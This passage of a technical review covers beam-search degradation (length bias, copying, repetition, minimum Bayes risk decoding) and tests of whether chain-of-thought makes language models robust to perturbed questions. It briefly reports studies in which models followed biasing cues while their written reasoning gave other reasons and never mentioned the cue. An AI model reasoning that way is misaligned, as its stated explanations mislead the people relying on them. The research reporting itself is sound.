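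Other experiments also found that normalization helps but doesn't solve the problem. Koehn and Knowles found that it improved the best score in five of the eight language pairs and moved the best beam width to between 30 and 50 in almost all of them, but quality still fell at larger widths. Murray and Chiang instead added a fixed reward for every word and tuned its size. This recovered 22 points at a width of 1,000 and left the system less than one point below its best result. Stahlberg and Byrne object that such corrections have no basis in probability and often need retuning when the beam width changes. This is a fair criticism of the model, but it may not matter to a user who has already chosen a width.

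### Copied sentences and unlikely beginnings

Length corrections can't remove a bad output that has the right length, such as a copy of the source sentence. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, traced such copies to the training data. In two standard datasets, the supposed translation was largely a copy of the source in 1.1% to 2.0% of sentence pairs. Their English-to-French system copied the source for 2.6% of sentences with greedy decoding, 2.9% at beam width 5 and 3.5% at beam width 20.

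"Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation" tested whether copies of source sentences in the training data caused the drop in quality by training English-to-German systems on data without copies, then adding some at random. Replacing 1% of the translations with copies lowered the score at beam width 20 by 3.3 BLEU points. At 10%, every beam search tested lost more than half its score, while greedy decoding lost less.

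The probabilities at each position explain why width matters. The model was very unlikely to start copying, but after about three copied tokens it was almost certain to continue. Suppose the first copied token has a probability of 0.01 and each later one 0.99, while every token of a proper translation has 0.75. After 20 tokens, the copy has a probability of 0.0083 and the translation 0.0032, but the copy only becomes the more probable of the two at the seventeenth token. Greedy decoding and a narrow beam have discarded the copy long before then, but a wide beam may still hold it.

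Filtering the training data and blocking outputs that overlapped too much with the source removed most of the decline. Together they brought the system 0.5 points above the original. With clean training data, wider beams improved the translations. These results are good evidence that copies caused much of the beam search curse in these systems, though copies can't explain the decline in image captioning.

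Cohen and Beck offer a more general account, in which copying is one case of a text that begins with an improbable token and continues with very probable ones. They measure how far each token falls short of the best choice at its position:

$$g_t=\max_{w}\log P(w\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})-\log P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

In an example from Cohen and Beck's slides, the French word "comment" can continue with "vas", "est" or "venu", whose log-probabilities are −0.69, −0.92 and −2.99. Their gaps from the most probable word are therefore 0, 0.23 and 2.30. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable word, so its gap is always zero.

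Leaving the greedy path can improve a translation. In English-to-German translation with a beam width of 5, 386 translations started with a token other than the greedy choice, and 200 of these scored better than the greedy translation while 169 scored worse. Wider beams added more early departures, and the added departures mostly made the translation worse. Harmful departures also tended to have larger gaps than helpful ones.

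When Cohen and Beck barred tokens with a gap above a tuned threshold, quality stopped falling at wide beams. On its own, this is weak evidence for their explanation, because some threshold was bound to work. A threshold of zero turns beam search into greedy decoding, whose quality doesn't depend on beam width. The difference in gaps between helpful and harmful departures is stronger evidence.

### Repetition in open-ended text

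In open-ended writing, the most familiar failure is repetition. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) describes a test in which GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, continued a news story about unicorns in the Andes. With a beam width of 32, it repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. At widths of 64 and above, it stopped immediately after the prompt, another case of the empty output.

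"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" found that the probability of a phrase rises each time the text repeats it. This held for the vast majority of phrases tested, whatever their length, and even for phrases sampled at random.

Repetition can take over quickly. Suppose a model repeats a ten-token sentence, and each token has a probability of 0.5 the first time, 0.8 the second, 0.95 the third and 0.99 the fourth. The whole sentence then has a probability of about 0.001 the first time, 0.11 the second, 0.60 the third and 0.90 the fourth. If any new sentence also has a probability of about 0.001, another repeat is far more probable than something new. Beam search compares total probabilities, so it tends to stay in the loop. Sampling can still break out by drawing a less probable token.

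Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, trace repetition in a model's output to its training data. They found a strong correlation between the two, and they greatly reduced repetition in the output by reducing the model's attention to repeated words during training. They also argue that several earlier remedies worked because they penalized repetition in the training data. This fits with the feedback loop, since a model trained on many repeated phrases learns that a phrase that has just appeared is likely to appear again.

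### Why a narrow beam works

Beam search works well at moderate widths even though the most probable text is often bad. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, suggest that this is because a narrow search favors texts that spread their information evenly. They measure the information in a token by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability. An empty translation has a lot of surprisal in one token, while a fluent sentence has a little in each.

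The idea comes from the uniform information density hypothesis in cognitive science. According to this hypothesis, "the family that you cook for" is easier to read than "the family you cook for" because "that" signals the start of the clause before the reader gets to its content. Without "that", the word "you" both signals the clause and begins its content.

Meister and colleagues look for a score that beam search maximizes exactly. For greedy decoding, they use the text's log-probability minus a penalty:

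$$\log P(w_1,\dots,w_T)-\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T}g_t^2$$

The $g_t$ are the gaps that Cohen and Beck measured, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the highest-scoring text is the one that greedy decoding produces. A similar penalty on sets of $k$ texts gives beam search.

Even a small penalty can rule out an empty translation. In the earlier example, the empty text has a log-probability of −6.91 and the 20-token translation has −7.13, so the empty text scores higher without a penalty. But its only token has a gap of 6.55, which squares to 42.9, while the full translation has no gaps if each of its tokens is the most probable choice at its position. Any $\lambda$ above about 0.005 therefore gives the full translation the higher score.

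The theorem explains little by itself, because an unlimited penalty automatically excludes any text that departs from the greedy path. The experiments are stronger evidence. In translation, texts with more even surprisal had clearly higher BLEU scores, and exact search with a suitable penalty performed about as well as beam search. With the penalties, quality also declined less at wide beams.

Evenness can't be the full explanation, though. A text that keeps repeating itself has very even surprisal, since every token is close to certain. Holtzman and colleagues found that human writing varied more in its token probabilities than beam search output did. Meister and colleagues limit their hypothesis to texts with about the same content, such as alternative translations of one sentence. Their explanation is plausible for those texts, but it doesn't extend to stories or essays, where a decoder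 can make surprisal more even by leaving content out.

### Is the most probable text representative?

In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) question the goal of finding the most probable text, known as maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding. A translation model spreads its probability over a huge number of texts, and the most probable one may hold so little of the total that its faults reveal almost nothing about the rest.

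They drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence from models that translate between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala, in both directions. On test sentences, the different translations together covered only 6.9% to 9.1% of the total probability for German and less than 1% for Nepali and Sinhala. For most of the Nepali and Sinhala sentences, all 1,000 translations were different.

Empty translations were rare. Depending on the language pair, between 2.8% and 33.3% of the test sentences had at least one, and those sentences had only 1.2 on average. An empty translation can therefore be the most probable output and still appear only about once in a thousand tries. On sentences similar to the training data, the random translations also had about the right length and vocabulary, while beam search output was usually too short.

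This makes the decoding rule partly responsible, but it doesn't rule out faults in the model. On METEOR, another measure of similarity to a human translation, single random translations averaged 22.4, compared with 28.6 for beam search. Ott and colleagues also found that models spread probability too widely. Two human translations of the same English sentence into French had an expected BLEU score of 44.5 against each other, compared with 28.6 for two random translations from their model.

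Even a perfect model could have an empty or copied text as its most probable output. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine training data in which a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the outputs come from a set of 10 bad texts, and the rest come evenly from $N$ good ones. Each bad text then has probability $\varepsilon/10$ and each good one $(1-\varepsilon)/N$. A good text remains the most probable as long as

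$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{N}>\frac{\varepsilon}{10}.$$

If a short sentence has 20 good translations, bad outputs can make up as much as a third of the data before one of them becomes the most probable output. A scientific paper might have $2^{100}$ possible good abstracts, which lowers the limit to a fraction of about $8\times10^{-30}$. A bad abstract that appears once in a trillion examples would then be the most probable one, although someone sampling from the model would practically never see it.

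The argument explains why the problem is worse for tasks with more acceptable answers. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (2022) compared translation with grammar correction, where a sentence usually has few valid corrections. Wide beams made translations worse but did not hurt grammar correction, although both systems used the same type of network.

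Sampling has the opposite weakness. Yoshida and colleagues also imagine 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. A random story from a perfect model has ten mistakes on average, while the most probable story has none. (The paper puts the chance of drawing a story without mistakes at $10^{-100}$, but it is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003.) Searching for the most probable text therefore protects against scattered errors that each take a different form, while sampling is safer when a few bad texts recur word for word.

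### Do large language models still have this problem?

The clearest test on larger models also comes from Yoshida and colleagues. They ran exact search on LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, and on Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions trained further to follow instructions and chat. Across 1,000 instructions, the most probable response was empty 70.7% of the time for LLaMA, 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco. Some of the other responses were also useless. LLaMA's often repeated the prompt, and 46 of Alpaca's were placeholders for missing output.

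They conclude that neither size nor further training seems to reduce the problem. But in their results, Alpaca and Guanaco, which are further-trained versions of LLaMA, give far fewer empty responses than LLaMA does, so further training does seem to reduce that part of the problem. The remaining empty responses were mostly to open-ended questions, as we would expect from the argument about good and bad texts.

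Beam search at ordinary widths may never reach these outputs. In *Salute the Classic* (2024), a large language model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs translated from German to English. Wider beams raised the BLEU score and barely changed a separate measure of similarity in meaning, so the beam search curse did not appear at the widths tested. Shi and colleagues also found that chat models concentrate their probability on fewer tokens than base models do, which should make the most probable text more representative. This inference comes from small models and is weakest for long answers with many acceptable wordings.

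In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues still describe beam search as prone to repetition. They say that contrastive search, which penalizes token sequences that have already appeared, suppresses repetition better with a similar amount of computation.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

If good outputs are individually improbable but resemble one another, a decoder can look for the output that agrees best with the others. Minimum Bayes risk decoding does this by sampling $S$ texts $y^{(1)},\dots,y^{(S)}$ from the model and choosing

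$$h^*=\arg\max_{h\in H}\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}u(h,y^{(s)}).$$

Here $H$ is the set of candidates, usually the same samples, and the utility function $u$ measures how good $h$ would be if $y^{(s)}$ were the correct answer. In translation, $u$ is typically an automatic metric such as BLEU or METEOR. The method uses the samples in place of human translations, so it needs no correct answers.

Suppose a model gives an empty translation a probability of 0.10, twelve nearly identical good translations 0.07 each, and one wrong translation 0.06. Let $u$ be 1 for identical texts, 0.9 for two different good translations, 0.2 for a good and the wrong one, and 0 for the empty text and any other. With many samples, the average utilities approach these values:

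| Output | Probability | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Empty translation | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Each good translation | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| Wrong translation | 0.06 | 0.23 |

A good translation scores 0.07 from matching itself, 11 × 0.07 × 0.9 = 0.693 from the other good ones and 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.012 from the wrong one, for a total of 0.775. The empty translation matches only itself, so its score is just its own probability. A perfect search for the most probable text would return the empty translation, while minimum Bayes risk decoding returns one of the good ones.

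Eikema and Aziz point out that searching for the most probable text is a special case of minimum Bayes risk decoding, in which $u$ is 1 for an exact match and 0 for everything else. That is a strict standard for translation, where changing one word may not matter. It is reasonable for one-word answers, but there the method gives no improvement over choosing the most probable answer. If a model outputs "Sydney" more often than "Canberra", minimum Bayes risk decoding with exact matching also selects "Sydney".

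With 30 samples per sentence, Eikema and Aziz obtained an average METEOR score of 28.8 on test sentences, against 28.6 for beam search. Compared with beam search, scores rose from 31.3 to 34.9 for English to Nepali and from 30.3 to 34.8 for English to Sinhala, but fell from 34.9 to 31.5 for English to German. They also fell slightly for Nepali and Sinhala to English. Picking the best of the 30 samples by comparing each with the human translation would have raised the average to 32.0, so the samples contained better translations than the method chose.

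The method compares every candidate with every sample, so the computation grows quickly. Thirty samples need 900 comparisons, and 256 need 65,536. The method also can't return an answer that the model didn't write. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) avoids the second limitation by converting a large language model's answers into a structure that allows averaging. If three samples estimate a quantity at 10, 12 and 17, and the penalty for an error is its square, the best answer is the mean, 13, which none of the samples gave. In the paper's experiments, answers computed this way did better than answers chosen from the raw texts.

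The choice of utility function matters a lot. Many metrics give a different score when the candidate and the sample are swapped, so *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) scores each pair both ways and varies the weight of each score. The paper tests this on twelve combinations of dataset and language direction, using four metrics and 256 samples per sentence from a small translation model. The effect of the weights depended much more on the metric than on the dataset or language. BERTScore, which compares texts by their representations in a language model, improved consistently with suitable weights.

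Results like these can overstate how well the method works. Sakai and colleagues judged the translations with the same metric that had selected them, and so did Eikema and Aziz. They note that metrics such as BLEU and COMET have passed checks against human preferences and are therefore a reasonable stand-in for human judgment. But a metric that agrees with people on ordinary translations can still make mistakes, and choosing the highest scorer among 256 candidates favors translations that the metric overrates. For example, a metric that counts shared words hardly distinguishes a dose of 15 mg from one of 50 mg, so a translation with typical wording and the wrong dose could win. Researchers can measure how much of a gain is real by scoring the chosen translations with a different kind of metric or, better, by having human translators judge them.

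## Does chain-of-thought make answers less sensitive to changes in the question?

Chain-of-thought helps most with problems that take several steps. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can do very little before giving an immediate answer. If it writes down intermediate results, they become part of its input and it can build on them. For example, 17 × 24 is hard to compute in one step, but 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408 are each easy. Chain-of-thought usually helps less with questions about a single fact, such as the capital of Australia.

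Chain-of-thought can raise accuracy without making a model more robust. Suppose it raises accuracy from 80% to 90% on clean questions and from 76% to 86% on questions with typos. Typos still lower accuracy by 4 points. In principle, chain-of-thought could make this loss smaller or larger. Writing out its reasoning lets a model restate a garbled question properly before answering it, but also gives it more chances to pick up a misleading detail and base later steps on it.

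### How much does the wording matter?

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, changed the wording of six multiple-choice tests in fifteen ways. The changes fall into four groups:

- Word-level changes include typos, extra spaces, split or merged words, and missing small words such as "the".
- Padding puts quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the prompt.
- Added text gives the model a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory restatement of the question.
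- Paraphrases reword the question. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote them.

None of these changes should affect the right answer. GPT-5 checked 2,400 questions with the riskiest word-level changes and found only five that had lost essential information, for example because a change had broken up the phrase "greater than".

The table gives the loss from the most harmful change in each group, in percentage points of average accuracy over the six tests:

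| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

These are worst cases, and many changes did much less harm. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.28 points to typos but only 0.19 to extra spaces around punctuation. The low figures for paraphrases may understate how sensitive the models are to rewording, because GPT-4o may have put the questions into a more standard form that is easier to answer.

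The models in these tests were instructed to analyze each question before answering and could reason as they liked, so the losses occurred even though they could write a chain-of-thought. GPT-5 ran with its internal reasoning set to the minimum, so its results may not hold when it has more time to reason.

Romanou and colleagues also ask how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the questions and how much from their wording. Let $Y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ the question and $P$ the wording. The variance then splits into two parts:

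$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_D\bigl(\mathbb{E}_P[Y\mid D]\bigr)}_{\text{item difficulty}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\bigl[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\bigr]}_{\text{prompt sensitivity}}$$

Item difficulty is large when the model gets some questions right in every wording and others wrong in every wording. Prompt sensitivity is large when rewording a question often changes whether the model gets it right.

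Suppose a model answers two questions, each worded four ways, and gets the first right every time and the second right twice. Its success rates are 1 and 0.5, the average is 0.75, and the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Item difficulty accounts for 0.0625 of this and prompt sensitivity for 0.125, so two thirds of the variance comes from the wording. In the real data, wording accounted for about half of the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones.

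These shares are probably too high, because the researchers ran each wording only once. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, whatever the wording. Wording has no effect on its accuracy, but its answers still vary at random between runs, and the formula would count nearly all of that variation as an effect of wording. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their figure as an upper limit. Claude Opus 4.5 ran at temperature 0, which should reduce the problem.

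The share also depends on which changes the researchers choose, since harsher changes raise it automatically. It is useful for comparing models on the same set of changes but means little as a fixed property of a model. A single type of change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, so the comparison between models is also unstable.

### A direct test on Claude Opus 4.5

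Romanou and colleagues then ran Claude Opus 4.5 with and without chain-of-thought prompting. They used the three word-level changes that did the most damage, which were typos, missing small words and extra spaces between words:

| | Clean questions | Changed questions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without chain-of-thought | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 points |
| With chain-of-thought | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 points |

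Chain-of-thought reduced the loss by 0.41 points, or about 15%. The paper's figure of 17% comes from dividing by the smaller loss. With nearly 250,000 answers, even a difference this small is statistically significant.

Whether this counts as greater robustness depends on the measure. Without a chain, the changes raised the error rate from 8.00% to 10.79%, an increase of 35%. With a chain, they raised it from 6.98% to 9.36%, an increase of 34%. The chain therefore removed about 13% of the errors on both clean and changed questions. It made the model more accurate in general, and the smaller drop in accuracy, in percentage points, is roughly what we would expect from a model that makes fewer mistakes.

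Chain-of-thought also turned some right answers into wrong ones. In a comparison of 83,870 questions, the model was right only with chain-of-thought on 4.1% and right only without it on 1.7%. These percentages are the shares of questions that just one of the two methods got right, although the paper's main text calls them error rates. In about three in ten of those cases, the right answer was the one given without chain-of-thought. On two of the six tests, MathQA and TruthfulQA, chain-of-thought brought little or no improvement.

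Romanou and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought helps only when changes to the question leave the reasoning intact. They had GPT-5 grade the chains from 0 to 100. The average grade was about 89 on clean questions and about 2 points lower on changed ones, and chains with higher grades led to right answers more often. The explanation is plausible, but these grades are weak evidence for it. The grading prompt included the correct answer, so GPT-5 may have marked chains down for reaching a wrong answer, although the prompt told it not to.

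### When the chain repairs the question

A few typos leave a question readable, so there may be little for chain-of-thought to correct. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, tested much heavier damage. They inserted invisible characters after every letter, space and punctuation mark, with the aim of stopping students from pasting exam questions into chatbots. The text looks ordinary to a person, but a model receives single letters with meaningless tokens between them.

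They tried this on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems from earlier sections, with a version of Qwen3 30B that can switch its long reasoning on and off:

| Invisible characters after each visible one | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.1% | 95.6% |
| 1 | 43.4% | 57.5% |
| 2 | 4.7% | 7.0% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 2.2% |

With one invisible character, thinking reduced the loss in accuracy from 50.7 points to 38.1, a much larger benefit than in the test on Claude Opus 4.5. With three invisible characters, thinking made no useful difference. The choice of model mattered more than whether thinking was on. DeepSeek's reasoning model did far better, solving 70.6% of the problems with three invisible characters, compared with 94.4% of the unmodified problems.

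Zhuo and colleagues also examined what Qwen3 wrote with thinking off, when it still shows some working. They sorted its responses to the problems with one invisible character by whether it first wrote out a clean version of the question:

| What the model did | Share of responses | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Restored the question correctly | 22.4% | 93% |
| Restored it with mistakes | 44.9% | 28% |
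| Did not restore it | 32.7% | 33% |

By itself, this could mean only that short, simple problems are easier both to restore and to solve. But when the researchers told the model to remove the noise first, its accuracy rose from 43.4% to 66.0%, and adding a worked example of a restored question raised it to 78.8%. With thinking on, the instruction raised accuracy from 57.5% to 72.8%.

So a single instruction helped the ordinary mode more than switching on long reasoning did. For damaged text, the chain's content seems to matter more than its length. Starting the chain by restoring the question can remove most of the harm, but if the restoration is faulty, the chain may be no better than having no chain at all.

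### Mixed results on programming

Damage to a programming question can also spread when the model copies it into its program. In *Brittlebench*, word-level changes cut Qwen3 32B's score on the HumanEval problems from 37.20% to 0.92%. The model often copied errors such as "numbe r" for "number", and the program failed to run. These failures don't show that the model misunderstood the task.

Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, avoided part of this problem by changing only the description of each task and keeping the function's name and parameters the same. They used 210 difficult algorithm problems from the MHPP set and 298 tasks from BigCodeBench, which are more practical. For chain-of-thought, the model first wrote pseudocode, an outline of the program in plain language, and then the program.

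Even on clean descriptions, the chain didn't reliably help. These are success rates on the first attempt:

| Model | Tasks | Without chain | With chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 13B | MHPP | 17.1% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | MHPP | 25.2% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | BigCodeBench | 7.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | MHPP | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | MHPP | 21.9% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | MHPP | 55.2% | 49.0% |

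Over all settings, the difference was not statistically significant. Liu and colleagues think that the GPT-5 models already plan internally, so written pseudocode only adds length and more chances for mistakes.

They compared robustness on two of the models, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. The table shows how much each type of change altered the success rate, as a percentage of the original rate:

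| Change to the description | Without chain | With chain |
|---|---|---|
| Random capital letters | 9.71 | 12.67 |
| Swapped neighboring letters | 15.81 | 16.70 |
| Replaced letters | 14.46 | 19.67 |
| Added synonyms | 12.53 | 8.03 |
| Substituted synonyms | 16.33 | about 8 |
| Changed word endings | 10.12 | 22.11 |
| Translation to another language and back | 10.27 | 6.42 |

The paper has a misprint in the figure for substituted synonyms with a chain. The two columns average 12.7 and 13.4, so the chain brought no overall gain. With the chain, changes were smaller for synonyms and translation but larger for damaged spelling and word endings. Liu and colleagues suggest that changes to letters and word endings disrupt grammatical cues that a chain depends on. The chain may help with synonyms because the model restates the task in its own words before writing any code.

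Some of this pattern could be chance, since it would be surprising if replacing "returns" with "returned" really did more damage than replacing random letters. The figures ignore direction, so a success rate that rises from 10% to 12% counts the same as one that falls from 10% to 8%. The numbers of solved tasks are also small. DeepSeek-Coder solved about 22 of the BigCodeBench tasks on its first attempt without a chain, so two tasks more or fewer would count as a change of 9%. The models also sampled at temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0, which could easily produce differences of that size even if the description stayed the same.

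One of the paper's examples shows how a small change to the question can change a model's chain of thought. The task is to order jobs, taking the shortest first whenever several are waiting. With the original description, Qwen2.5-Coder's outline sorted all the jobs by length and ignored their start times. With random capital letters in the description, its outline kept track of the time and chose among the jobs that had already arrived, which is the better plan. But the resulting program never removes finished jobs from its list, so it would run forever. Both programs are wrong, so a measure based only on whether answers are correct would not detect that the model had changed its whole approach.

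Liu and colleagues also tried a prompt that warns the model about possible noise in the task description. On clean MHPP tasks, the warning alone raised Qwen2.5-Coder's success rate from 26.2% to 32.4%, while chain-of-thought alone raised it by only 1.4 points. Using both gave 31.0%, slightly lower than the warning alone.

### Irrelevant facts and biasing cues

A question can also be readable but contain text that the model should ignore. Zhuo and colleagues put irrelevant background text of three lengths before the GSM8K problems. With the longest text, Qwen3 30B's accuracy changed little in either mode, going from 94.1% to 93.2% with thinking off and from 95.6% to 96.1% with thinking on.

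The text mattered much more when it also contained invisible characters. With one after each visible character, the longest background cut accuracy from 43.4% to 5.2% with thinking off and from 57.5% to 22.3% with thinking on. Irrelevant text seems to do little harm when the model can easily recognize it, and more when the model must first decode it. General background is also easier to ignore than details that look relevant. If a problem about the price of apples mentions that the shop sold 12 pears, the extra number looks like part of the calculation, and the model can include it in its chain of thought.

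A biasing cue points to a particular answer without giving a reason for it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right option was always A. In another version, the user suggested an answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the cue, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 points across thirteen reasoning tasks. Their chains gave other reasons for the answer and did not mention the cue, which made the problem harder to spot.

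Those models are out of date, but cues can still mislead newer ones. In Huang and Zhang's replays, the model that changed its correct answers did so without writing out any reasoning, so a cue can mislead a model even without a chain of thought. The most reliable check is to ask the same question with and without the cue and compare the answers, since the chain of thought may not show what caused them.

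### Do thinking models handle noise worse?

Agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, receive misleading information from tools as well as from users. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added noise from both sources to tests of customer service, everyday tasks such as deliveries, and search. The users gave vague or contradictory instructions, drifted off topic or added irrelevant details. The tools failed, left out data or returned false and misleading results.

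Another language model generated the noise. The researchers tuned that model's instructions so that the noise would lower the performance of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, as much as possible while keeping every task solvable. The noise is therefore closer to a deliberate attack than to ordinary mistakes. Performance fell by an average of 20.8% across all models.

Wang and colleagues report that thinking models were less robust than non-thinking ones in most scenarios. They read the models' reasoning and conclude that thinking models often mistake noise for an important signal and build an elaborate argument around it. They attribute this to the training data, which developers usually clean so thoroughly that models learn to treat everything in a prompt as meaningful. Turpin and colleagues saw similar behavior with biasing cues, but Wang and colleagues don't report how often their models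 mistook noise for a signal.

The paper's main results don't clearly support the claim about robustness. Comparing all thinking models with all non-thinking ones mixes the effect of thinking with other differences between the models. Eight models appear in both forms, which allows a fairer comparison. This is the average share of their original score that they kept under noise:

| Test and source of noise | Thinking off | Thinking on |
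|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service), tools | 63% | 67% |
| τ²-bench, users | 89% | 90% |
| VitaBench (everyday tasks), tools | 73% | 75% |
| VitaBench, users | 79% | 82% |
| Search, tools | 79% | 79% |

In the 40 comparisons, the thinking version kept a larger share of its score in 24, a smaller share in 15 and the same share in one. Many of the gaps are tiny, and scores vary between runs by up to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. These results suggest a slight advantage for thinking, if any. The researchers had tuned the noise against o3, yet it kept 81% of its score under tool noise on τ²-bench, more than any other model in the study.

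The differences between models are larger, with thinking helping some and hurting others. Under tool noise on VitaBench, Qwen3-Max kept 72% with thinking and 64% without, while Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 48% with thinking and 62% without. Contradictory instructions were the most harmful kind of user noise, and outright failures were the most harmful kind of tool noise. Redundant information from tools did relatively little damage. A longer chain has no obvious way to help when a tool fails, because reasoning can't supply data the tool never returned.

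### Does a longer chain shrink the effect?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, try to settle the matter with mathematics. They treat reasoning as a loop. The question is a list of numbers, $x$, and the model's internal state after step $k$ is another list, $h_k$. Each state depends on the previous state and on the question:

$$h_k=f(h_{k-1},x),\qquad h_0=0$$

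Now change the question by $\delta$ and run the loop again. Let $\varepsilon_k$ be the difference between the two states after step $k$. The theory assumes that a single step can enlarge differences only at limited rates, a property named Lipschitz continuity:

$$\lVert f(h,x)-f(h',x')\rVert\le\gamma\lVert h-h'\rVert+C\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The number $\gamma$ limits how much of an existing difference carries over to the next step, and $C$ limits how much new difference the changed question adds. Wang and colleagues assume that $\gamma$ is below 1, so old differences fade. But the model keeps reading the changed question, which adds a new difference at every step. After $K$ steps, they find that

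$$\lVert\varepsilon_K\rVert\le\left(A\gamma^K+\frac{C(1-\gamma^K)}{1-\gamma}\right)\lVert\delta\rVert$$

where $A$ is the largest possible ratio between the difference after the first step and the size of the change.

They conclude that more steps make a model less sensitive to changes in its input, and that even an endless chain can't remove the effect completely. Neither conclusion follows from the formula. To see why, rewrite the expression in brackets as

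$$\frac{C}{1-\gamma}+\left(A-\frac{C}{1-\gamma}\right)\gamma^K.$$

As $K$ grows, $\gamma^K$ shrinks towards zero. The bound therefore falls only if $A$ is greater than $C/(1-\gamma)$, and rises if $A$ is smaller. With $\gamma=0.5$ and $C=1$, the dividing line is 2:

| Steps | Bound with A = 1 | Bound with A = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 1.94 | 2.13 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 2.01 |
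| Endless | 2 | 2 |

Wang and colleagues' assumptions rule out the improvement they describe, which appears in the column with $A=4$. Both runs start from the same state, $h_0=0$, so only the question differs during the first step. By the Lipschitz condition, the difference after that step is at most $C\lVert\delta\rVert$, so $A$ can't be greater than $C$. It therefore can't be greater than $C/(1-\gamma)$ either, and the bound never falls.

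The source of the problem is in the paper's proof. It correctly derives a bound whose first term is $\gamma^K\lVert\varepsilon_0\rVert$, where $\varepsilon_0$ is the difference before the first step. In the next line but one, $\varepsilon_1$ takes its place. But $\varepsilon_0$ is zero, so the first term should disappear, leaving

$$\lVert\varepsilon_K\rVert\le\frac{C(1-\gamma^K)}{1-\gamma}\lVert\delta\rVert.$$

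In the example, this gives 1 after one step, 1.5 after two and 1.88 after four. The published bound is still valid because it only adds a term that can't be negative. But any decrease in the published bound as $K$ grows comes entirely from that unnecessary term.

The bound is only an upper limit, so a rising bound doesn't mean that longer chains are more sensitive. The real difference could shrink as the bound grows. For the same reason, the bound doesn't show that some effect always remains, even with endless chains. Proving that would need a lower bound. The upper bound approaches $C/(1-\gamma)$, which is above zero, but the real difference could still be zero. For example, a model that ignores a certain typo completely can satisfy the assumption with $\gamma=0.5$ and $C=1$, and the bound then allows a difference of up to twice the size of the change. Wang and colleagues give the example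 of turning a numerical problem into a coding problem, which no amount of reasoning could undo. But that replaces the question with a different one, so it isn't evidence about typos or paraphrases.

They also estimated $\gamma$ from real models and always found a value below 1. This doesn't settle the direction of the bound, which also depends on $A$ and $C$, whose values they don't report. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimates were 0.476, 0.218 and 0.014 on three tests. If the formula described the model well, we would expect these estimates to be closer together.

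In the paper's experiments, four small models answered questions from three difficult tests, including competition mathematics (MATH) and graduate-level science (GPQA). The researchers kept the questions the same but varied the instructions around them, using between 11 and 29 prompts for each combination of model and test. They measured how much the answers to each question varied, on a scale from 0 (all the same) to 1 (all different).

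Answers from longer chains were generally less spread out, although answers from one-step chains also had fairly low spread, probably because the models used them for easy questions. A serious weakness of the main comparison is that it pools all the models. On MATH, Qwen3 8B solved 77.2% of the problems and had a spread of 0.097, while Llama 2 7B solved 14.2% and had a spread of 0.475. The stronger models also tend to write longer chains, so longer chains could be linked to lower spread even if adding steps to a given model's chain had no effect on spread.

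In a further experiment, the researchers prompted the models to reason in exactly $K$ steps, with $K$ from 1 to 16. The spread fell as the number of steps increased and then leveled off. This is better evidence because the researchers tried to set the length themselves. But the models didn't always write $K$ steps, and the analysis uses the number they wrote, so the reasoning for harder questions may again have differed in length from the reasoning for easier ones. The researchers also asked for at most 16 steps, so we can't tell from this experiment what would happen with hundreds.

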